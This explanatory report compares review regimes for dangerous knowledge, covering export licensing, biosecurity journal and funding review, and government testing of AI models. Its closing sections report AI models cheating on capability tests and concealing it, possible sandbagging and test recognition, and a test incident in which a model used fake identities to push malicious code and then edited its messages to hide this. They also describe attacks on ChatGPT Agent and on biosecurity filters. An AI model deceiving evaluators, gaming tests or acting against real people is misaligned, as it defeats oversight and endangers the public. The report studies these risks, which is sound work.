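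BIS gives yearly totals for export licences of every kind, including deemed exports, in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* and its reports for fiscal years 2023 and 2025. It gave its latest totals by calendar year rather than by the US fiscal year, which ends in September.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 40,765 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
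| Approved | 87.2% | 85% | Not given |
| Returned without action | 10.8% | 13% | Not given |
| Denied | 1.9% | 2% | Not given |
| Average time | 37 days | 38 days | 62 days |

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 98% of the applications it did not return. This rate may overstate how easy approval was, because applicants who expect a refusal can withdraw first. It may also be a poor guide to later years, since BIS under the Trump administration has accused its predecessors of "rubber-stamping" applications.

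Decisions have become slower even though BIS handles fewer applications. BIS pointed out that a 43-day government shutdown held up reviews in late 2025, but the average wait had already reached 60 days in 2024. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a small survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that more than half of respondents reported average waits of over 180 days. Many of them exported semiconductor technology, which officials examine closely, so their waits were probably longer than most.

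The annual totals do not show which nationalities need deemed-export licences most often. BIS publishes separate statistics on deemed exports, most recently for 2018 to 2022. An older annual report suggests that Chinese nationals were prominent in the early years. In fiscal 2002, BIS approved 777 licences for China, more than for any other country, and about 310 of them (40%) were for deemed exports.

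A licence usually comes with conditions. The company might have to keep the engineer away from other controlled projects, and BIS relies largely on the company to do so. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on how buyers were using American exports, 1,786 of them after shipment. Inspectors can visit a factory to see whether a machine is still there, but they can't check what an engineer remembers or says on the telephone. Auditors have repeatedly found BIS's monitoring of deemed-export conditions weak. Still, a criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

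### Research meant for publication

*Export Controls* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that universities employ and teach many foreign scientists but apply for few licences. One reason is the fundamental research exclusion, under which the export rules do not apply to the results of research that scientists intend to publish, as long as they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons.

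The exclusion arose from the same worries as the NSA's review of cryptography papers. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology through open science. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded in 1982 that little of the lost technology had come from universities and that broad controls would damage research. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it federal policy that, as far as possible, "the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

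Under NSDD-189, an agency that wants to keep federally funded research secret should classify it, ideally before awarding the grant. Otherwise scientists can publish. The directive was meant to prevent a grey area in which research was officially open but officials could still object to a paper. It makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, and a later president could revoke the directive. The exclusion in the export rules is broader in that it also covers research the government did not fund.

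For example, a doctoral student from China, on a student visa, might study how flames spread. She films her experiments with an infrared camera sensitive enough to be on the control list and plans to publish the results. She needs no licence for this, because the camera stays in the laboratory and her results fall within the exclusion. Learning to operate the camera usually requires no licence either. For most items, the regulations define "use" technology as information on all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and she needs only the first.

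Suppose the camera's maker sends her supervisor unpublished drawings of the sensor so that the group can adapt it. Her experiments are the same and she still intends to publish, but the exclusion covers the results of research, not the technology a company supplies for it. The university has to find the export-control code for the drawings and check whether it requires a licence for China. If it does, she cannot look at the drawings until BIS approves. A Chinese labmate with a green card would not need a licence to see them, and nobody would if the maker had put them on a public website.

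The contract with the maker could also affect whether her results keep the exclusion. The maker can ask to read her paper before publication to check that it reveals no trade secrets. But if the university lets the maker decide whether she may publish at all, her results lose the exclusion too.

The exclusion mainly helps AI developers that publish their work. An open-weight model generally counts as published, so a foreign engineer can study it without a licence. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so it could not rely on the exclusion for Fable 5.

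### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The deemed-export rule works best when an employer knows who will learn what. The California company can check an engineer's passport and visa, identify the technology and keep the engineer away from it until the licence arrives. A company that runs a hosted AI model may know only a customer's email address and payment card. It can estimate where a request comes from, but location is a poor guide to nationality. If Anthropic had blocked foreign internet addresses in June 2026, it would have cut off an American in Paris and left a French citizen in Chicago connected. Asking for passports would not have been enough either, because a French citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under the ordinary definition.

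Many people also use a model without logging in to it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points to internal tools with a model built in and to autonomous agents that send it requests. If an American insurer had built Fable 5 into its claims software, Anthropic would have seen requests from the insurer's account but could not have told which came from foreign employees. The insurer could have found out, but only by checking which employees were foreign and then changing the software to separate them from the rest.

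Anthropic had the same problem with its own staff. An employer waiting for an ordinary licence can give one engineer other work for two months, but the June letter covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees at once. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the letter, AI companies could need licences for foreign staff who merely maintain their systems.

The letter also left out the part of the ordinary rule that most limits the burden. Normally, whether someone needs a licence depends on their country, but this requirement applied worldwide. Anthropic therefore could not have reduced the task by first clearing citizens of close allies such as Canada.

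Anthropic also could not count on getting licences quickly. If it had applied on June 12 and waited the 2025 average of 62 days, it would have had an answer on August 13. On June 18, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Commerce for its criteria and timetable in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

With several months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to identify eligible users by having business customers certify their staff and individuals prove their status. Some cloud companies already run separate services for defence contractors that only Americans may operate. But such checks would inconvenience millions of harmless users, and a foreign spy could still borrow or steal an American's account. At short notice, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone.

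Commerce had avoided this kind of disruption when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It exempted deemed exports, so companies could keep sharing the related technology with Chinese nationals they employed in the United States. Officials told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that the benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of these workers would unlawfully pass technology to China. When BIS asked for public comments, most commenters supported the exemption, warning that licences would interfere with recruitment and remove experienced people from their jobs.

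The June 12 letter had no such exemption until two weeks later, when Commerce cleared Anthropic's staff and the trusted partners for Mythos 5. Approving organisations suits a hosted model better than sorting people by nationality, because the developer can check each organisation once and make it responsible for its staff. However, members of the public have no organisation to vouch for them.

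## Biology: security review of research papers

No federal office licenses biology papers. The export rules exempt published research, and under President Reagan's 1985 directive an agency that wants secrecy should classify a project before funding it. Agencies had classified very little research on pathogens. So when biologists began to publish results that alarmed security experts, journal editors, who could reject papers, and funding agencies, which could reject grants, were best placed to stop such work.

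Congress did regulate the pathogens themselves. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A laboratory needs the government's approval to keep anthrax bacteria, but not to publish a paper about them.

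### Mousepox, polio and the editors' statement

Early in 2001, Australian scientists reported in the *Journal of Virology* that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated. They had hoped the altered virus would make mice infertile, as a form of pest control. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers wondered whether a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine.

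In the summer of 2002, less than a year after the anthrax letters, a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that it had built a working poliovirus using the virus's published genetic sequence and pieces of mail-order DNA. Several members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal for printing the work.

Someone who read the polio team's grant proposal could have seen what the team was trying to do. The Australians had not expected their result, so nobody could have found the danger in their proposal, and the journal was the first outside body that could have caught it.

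In January 2003, editors, scientists and officials met in Washington to agree on how journals should handle papers that raised security concerns. *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Atlas, Campbell and colleagues, 2003) accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good. It said that such a paper should be changed or not published. The signatories included the editors of *Nature* and the *Journal of Virology*, and a programme manager from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons.

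More than 20 leading publishers made the commitment, according to *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, a news story by Hagmann in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*. Some observers considered it a "pre-emptive strike" to avoid heavy-handed government regulation. The cryptographers of 1981 had a similar motive, but their scheme sent manuscripts to the NSA, whereas the biology editors reviewed papers and made the decisions themselves.

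The editors also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. That promise is hard to reconcile with the first one, because a terrorist with the same training could usually repeat the work too.

The statement did not specify what made a paper dangerous. A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, another of the signatories, soon proposed seven types of experiment that deserved closer review. According to Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, these included work that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective or a microbe resistant to useful drugs. In 2004, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to which editors and officials could refer difficult cases.

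### How a microbiology journal reviews a manuscript

The American Society for Microbiology publishes 16 journals, including the one that printed the mousepox paper. *Biorisk Management Case Study*, from Stanford University, describes how the society checks manuscripts:

1. Software searches every manuscript for words and phrases of concern, including the names on the government's list of select agents and toxins.
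2. People also go through manuscripts with a set of questions about possible misuse. This happens alongside the software search, so either can raise a concern.
3. The society's own experts evaluate the manuscripts that raise concerns and make the final judgement.

The software and the human readers make different mistakes. A search for listed names will flag a harmless paper on anthrax vaccines, and it may miss a new danger in a virus that is not on the list, such as mousepox. A reader who asked whether the experiment had defeated a vaccine would have flagged the Australian mousepox paper. Either way, very few manuscripts lead to a serious dispute.

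A worried editor can ask the authors to explain the benefits of the work, describe their precautions or remove a passage. Some publishers go further. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer can consult outside experts and send a manuscript through a separate peer review that considers only the risk of misuse. It declines a paper if that risk outweighs the benefits, and it may correct, retract or remove one it has already published. Removal does little to stop anyone who has saved a copy, and rejected authors can try another journal or post the paper online.

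Editors can find experts on almost any virus, but they don't know what intelligence agencies know about who might want to misuse it. The NSABB's members had security clearances, so officials could brief them on threats as well as the science.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011 doctors had confirmed several hundred human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of the patients had died. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds, and scientists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

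Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin studied that question with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Each group produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. That autumn the government asked the NSABB to examine both.

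In 2005 the board supported publication of papers on the reconstructed flu virus that had caused the 1918 pandemic. But in December 2011 it recommended, for the first time, that journals leave out important details, though they could still print the general conclusions. It feared that somebody could use the details to make and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a story from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre.

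Both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) lists the official statements of those months, including a January 31 article in which the board defended its advice. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva disagreed with the board and preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay.

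Nobody managed to set up the restricted channel for sharing the withheld pages. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified for access, and then stop them from passing the details on. Export law made this harder, since authors who accepted the limits might have lost the research exemption and needed licences to share the pages.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. It took into account clarifications in the papers, the views of more flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information, according to an NIH statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Fouchier's new version made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets, and *Science* had given him more space to discuss the benefits for public health, according to CIDRAP's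 *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Kawaoka also thought a fuller explanation of the benefits had helped persuade the board.

The NSABB voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

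The majority thought that nobody could misuse the information in the near future. The six dissenters thought that somebody could use the details of Fouchier's study to endanger public health or national security, CTV News reported. They also doubted the main benefit, that health agencies could look for the same mutations in wild birds. They argued that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that "excessive attention to these mutations" could distract from more important ones.

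All 18 voters saw the same manuscripts and heard the same security information, so secrecy does not explain their disagreement. They disagreed about what other people could do with a method and how evolution would proceed in the wild, and both questions were hard to test. In cryptography, by comparison, the Electronic Frontier Foundation could show how weak a 56-bit key was by breaking one.

The vote was advisory. In a press statement, the NSABB (2012) said its recommendations would go to the NIH director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department would consult the rest of the government. NIH therefore helped decide whether to accept advice about experiments it had funded. In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the government agreed with the board. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, had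 already told reporters that he meant to publish "as soon as possible" if no legal problem remained, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. Both papers included the methods and the mutations, and neither journal printed a shortened version. The board's first advice therefore delayed the details by a little over four months for Kawaoka's paper and six for Fouchier's.

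### From papers to proposals

Officials learned from the H5N1 case that review should start before a manuscript is finished. By then the virus has been made, and the researchers have usually described the work to colleagues. Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the paper. A funding agency can act before the first experiment, and it needs no new law because nobody has a right to a grant.

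The first policy of this kind came out on March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. It applied to "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. An agency that found such a project had to agree with the scientists on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan might change the experiments or settle in advance how to publish the results. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the authors to leave out details.

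| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies checked the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities and other institutions had to look for such projects themselves |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Agencies stopped new funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals |
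| December 2017 | Health department framework | A panel in the department reviewed the riskiest proposals, and NIH lifted the pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules replaced the earlier ones, with a year to prepare |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government banned federal funding for such research |

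The 2014 pause had a different purpose from the review of the H5N1 papers. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Officials were now as worried about a virus escaping from a laboratory, which editing papers could not prevent, as about terrorists using published research.

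Under the 2017 framework, NIH first reviewed a proposal for its scientific merit. If NIH expected the work to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic, it sent the proposal to the health department's panel. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the scientists could answer the same question in a safer way. It then advised on whether to fund the work and on what conditions.

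None of this applied to a company that funded its own research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a mix of regulations and guidance, some of which covers only federally funded research. The 2024 policy simplified these rules by merging four documents, as NIH explained to its grant holders. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an order telling officials to replace it.

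Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability, and many are harmless. In June NIH began terminating or suspending existing projects that it considered dangerous. The order had given officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

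### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its results. The research must be capable of seriously harming society and must have, or run a substantial risk of having, at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects or weakening a vaccine against it. The policy covers any agent, whereas the 2012 policy covered only listed ones. New experiments like Fouchier's would probably be ineligible for federal money.

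A scientist who applies for a grant must state in writing whether the project could meet the definition. If she thinks it might, she and a university committee of at least five members first prepare a short analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to stay within the rules. The agency sends these to a new review body that serves the whole government. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or an urgent national-security case. The funding agency then makes the decision.

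A scientist who states that her project is safe does not go through this process, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of such statements each year. The policy also covers unexpected results like the mousepox one. If a scientist's work unexpectedly meets the definition, she must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she and her university can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

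The policy is confusing about research that only might be dangerous. Such research can get funding after review, but the policy's definition of a risk plan excludes any plan for carrying out even this "potential" kind. This probably means that scientists must redesign such a project until nobody doubts its safety, and the agencies will have to settle the point in their guidance.

The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such work in private laboratories. For now, it "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may later affect their eligibility for funds and contracts.

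The policy makes only suggestions to journals. They "should consider" procedures for reviewing risky manuscripts, and their editors could give such papers a stricter review than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication. But a scientist's risk plan can include controls on sharing information and a duty to alert a journal before submitting a paper, and the plan becomes a condition of the grant. A funder can therefore bind an author without giving orders to an editor, as the National Science Foundation did with Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant in 1980.

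The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories too broadly and that ending the research it prohibits would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

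The new system was not yet working in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had announced in July that the projects NIH had flagged would remain paused until the agency issued its own requirements. One section of the government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue them, a period that ended on November 17, while another gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still advised them in mid-November to watch for the guidance. By then, some projects had been on hold for well over a year.

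### Sharing sensitive data with approved readers

The restricted channel that officials could not build in 2012 would have offered an alternative to printing a dangerous detail or refusing the paper. Authors and editors tried a simpler version in 2013. Scientists in California had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and feared that no existing antitoxin would work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. The redaction proved temporary, because later tests found that an existing antitoxin worked. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2014) discussed the conflict between free access to data and the need to prevent misuse.

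*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) raised a larger version of the same problem. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and viruses. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from several organisations, tested whether AI could get around these checks. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while it may still do the same job, much as a student might paraphrase an essay to get it past a plagiarism detector.

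A research team designed over 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers but did not make any of them. Thousands got past the screening software. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix, which they installed before the paper came out in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software still missed a small fraction of the variants, according to *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, an NPR report published by WBHM.

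Other scientists needed the variants to check the results and build better software, but a criminal could use the same files to learn which designs get through. *Science* printed the paper without the variants and agreed to tiered access. The authors ranked their data and code by danger, with summaries in the lowest tier and the working software in the highest.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, decides who gets the restricted material. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement on use, which can include a promise of secrecy. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material openly once it is no longer dangerous, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS has a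 connection to the paper, since Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote it, works there.

The July 2026 policy would not have prevented this study, because it generally does not restrict purely computational research. The government relies more on checks when someone orders the DNA. Under NIH rules issued in November 2026, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting on July 13, 2027. The same will apply to machines that make DNA in the laboratory from October 11.

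Tiered access resembles the trusted-partner stage for AI models because in both, somebody checks the user instead of altering the product. But a scientist approved by IBBIS receives a copy of the files, while a partner using a hosted model never receives the model itself. If the scientist breaks the agreement, IBBIS can refuse her next request, but it cannot make sure she has deleted the files she already has.

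## Does review find danger and keep it contained?

Government testers have found serious faults in AI models, and the developers fixed many of them. Journals and licensing offices found much less, or at least recorded much less. Reviews have been worse at containing danger than at finding it. Foreign companies sold strong encryption while American ones could not export it, and Chinese models that anyone can download now match American ones after several months.

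### Rare dangers and false alarms

If dangerous work is rare, a careful reviewer can still be wrong about most of the work she flags. In an invented example, a journal receives 10,000 papers, 5 of them dangerous. Its reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so she flags 4 dangerous papers and about 100 harmless ones.

- She flags 5 × 0.80 = 4 dangerous papers.
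- She flags 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless papers.
- Of her 104 or so flags, 4 are right, which is just under 4%.

She also misses one dangerous paper. An editor who refused everything she flagged would suppress 25 harmless papers for each dangerous one.

In general, if *p* is the share of papers that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of harmless papers she flags, then the share of her flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. If she caught all five dangerous papers, still only about 5% of her flags would be correct. If she instead flagged 0.1% of harmless papers rather than 1%, about 29% would be correct.

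A journal can also send the flagged papers to a second reader. If that reader is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first, about 3.2 dangerous papers and 1 harmless one will still be flagged on average, so about three-quarters of the final flags are right. But using both readers misses an average of 1.8 of the 5 dangerous papers, compared with 1 for the first reader alone.

False alarms would be much less of a problem in AI testing than in the journal's review. Suppose a government tests 20 frontier models a year and 10 of them can hack well. A tester as accurate as the journal's reviewer would flag 8 of those 10 and probably none of the others, but the two missed models could matter a great deal. Officials would also have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, because no test can determine that.

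### What journals flagged

The American Society for Microbiology kept unusually good figures on its reviews. Dana Shea of the Congressional Research Service reported that the society received 13,929 manuscripts in 2002. Reviewers specially screened 313 that dealt with agents on the government's list, and two of those went to the society's full publications board, or about one in every 7,000 manuscripts received. The first screen selected roughly twice the share of papers that the hypothetical reviewer flagged, and the society then cleared nearly all of them.

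Most journals had no such procedure. Jan van Aken and Iris Hunger (2009) surveyed 28 major life-science journals, including Chinese and Russian ones. Few of the English-language publishers that answered had a formal biosecurity policy, and none of the Chinese or Russian journals did.

Patrone, Resnik and Chin (2012) used a larger, random sample of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of those (12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% (9 journals) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. The true shares may be lower, since editors with no policy had less reason to answer. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

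*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*, citing Patrone and colleagues, concludes that journals hardly ever reject a paper on biosecurity grounds. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors who faced worrying virus papers almost always chose to publish in full. They usually asked for more detail on laboratory safety and often printed an editorial about the benefits. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, which were over the 1918 flu virus, the bird flu viruses H5N1 and H7N1, and horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists had built from DNA they had ordered. All ended in a decision to publish.

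These figures could mean that very few papers are dangerous and editors correctly let the rest through, or that editors can't recognise a dangerous paper. In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Brian Rappert observed that institutions had disclosed little about how they carried out their assessments. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Review probably missed at least one dangerous paper, the mousepox paper of 2001, which went through ordinary peer review and alarmed people only after it was in print.

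The NSA flagged a much larger share of the cryptography papers it saw, nine of about 200. That is not surprising, because its reviewers knew exactly which results would hurt their own work, though they still approved the grant that led to RSA.

### What auditors found in deemed-export licensing

A journal's reviewers see every manuscript submitted to it, but the Commerce Department sees a deemed export only if an employer applies for a licence. If an engineer explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague and no one has applied, the transfer does not appear in the department's figures. Its high approval rates are therefore poor evidence of how well it detects dangerous transfers.

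A 2002 GAO report examined how Commerce looked for unlicensed transfers of technology to foreign nationals in the United States. In fiscal 2001 Commerce approved 822 applications for such transfers, known as deemed exports, and rejected 3. It also screened thousands of visa applications from people overseas who wanted to work in the United States, and picked out 160 cases for its enforcement staff to follow up. But it did not screen thousands of applications from foreigners already in the country who wanted to change to a work visa. Many of these applicants were graduates of American universities, the people most likely to be moving into a laboratory or a chip company.

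Commerce also had no system for tracking the 160 cases, so it could not readily tell the auditors how they had ended. Almost every licence carried security conditions, but senior officials admitted that staff did not regularly visit companies to check whether they complied. The officials blamed other priorities, a lack of staff and the difficulty of enforcing some of the conditions.

In March 2004, after interviewing officials and visiting companies, universities and federal laboratories, the department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*. He found that some researchers did not understand when they needed a licence, and that the rule itself had gaps. He wanted BIS to consider a person's country of birth as well as their latest citizenship, and to treat any one of the six kinds of "use" information as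 controlled instead of requiring all six. BIS considered both changes and dropped them in 2006.

In 2011 the GAO again found weaknesses in how Commerce looked for unlicensed releases, and again urged the department to make better use of immigration records. That year the immigration service began to require employers who sponsor certain foreign workers to certify whether the job needs an export licence. This makes employers consider the question, but an employer who misreads the rule will certify the wrong answer.

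All three audits examined procedures rather than how much technology foreign nationals actually passed on, and it is hard to see how an auditor could measure that. But they show that for a decade the office responsible for the rule was poorly placed to detect violations.

### What government testers found in AI models

Testers of AI models have a clearer record, because a developer can reproduce a fault and fix it. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a method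 of misleading the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, and attacked the released version later. Customers were therefore already using the product when CAISI found the flaws. A review that ended on launch day might have missed them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began working with OpenAI on a different problem, testing the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and access to the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing started again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports.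 Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its filters.

Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard for an ordinary criminal to find, because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and had told the testers how the safeguards worked. By the end, testers could not develop an attack that worked across the whole system without setting off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one. Anthropic described a similar experience that month. It had given both governments' testers prototypes of its filters, and one finding led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

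Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but they described specific faults and fixes, which is more than any journal or licensing office published about its reviews. OpenAI also concluded that ongoing work with testers can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch, which favours the older CAISI agreements over a 30-day window.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems and reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute had tried to break, though such tests may not find every weakness. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed about 40 times as much work to get past the safeguards of one model as they did for another released six months apart from it. If testers always find a way through, a threshold based on the time and skill they needed would separate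 good safeguards from bad ones better than a test of whether they found any weakness.

### Models that cheat on the test

A tester also has to know that a model's score reflects what the model actually did. On July 21, 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating had tried to cheat. The tests asked a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated limits. The institute counted it as cheating if the model broke those limits, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test.

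The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated most, in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Another AI model counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggested to AISI that how a company trains a model matters as much as the model's ability.

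Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. The institute's staff therefore checked the records of its published tests by hand, and they believe no undetected cheating inflated those results. Such checks take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Cheating had already seriously affected an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR.

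A model that cheats successfully looks more capable than it is, so cheating mostly produces false alarms. Tests can also underestimate a model. UK AISI has found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that allows too little can miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would uncover. A model might also underperform on purpose. The institute's 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but recorded no case of a model doing so unprompted. In April 2026, an AI agent in the institute's closed test environment worked out the institute's name and part of its research history there. A model might therefore be able to recognise government testing and behave differently during it.

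### The test that reached real people

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, UK AISI compared two simulated networks by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

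In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert person.

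Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the other nine runs with misbehavior were all Mythos 5's, it misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a weak guide to other settings because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, and in later runs the model found and used accounts left over from an earlier run. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, so the model believed it could not succeed within the rules. But models also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know when the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

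The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because nobody had built a real-time monitor for the tests. The institute is adding one and now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

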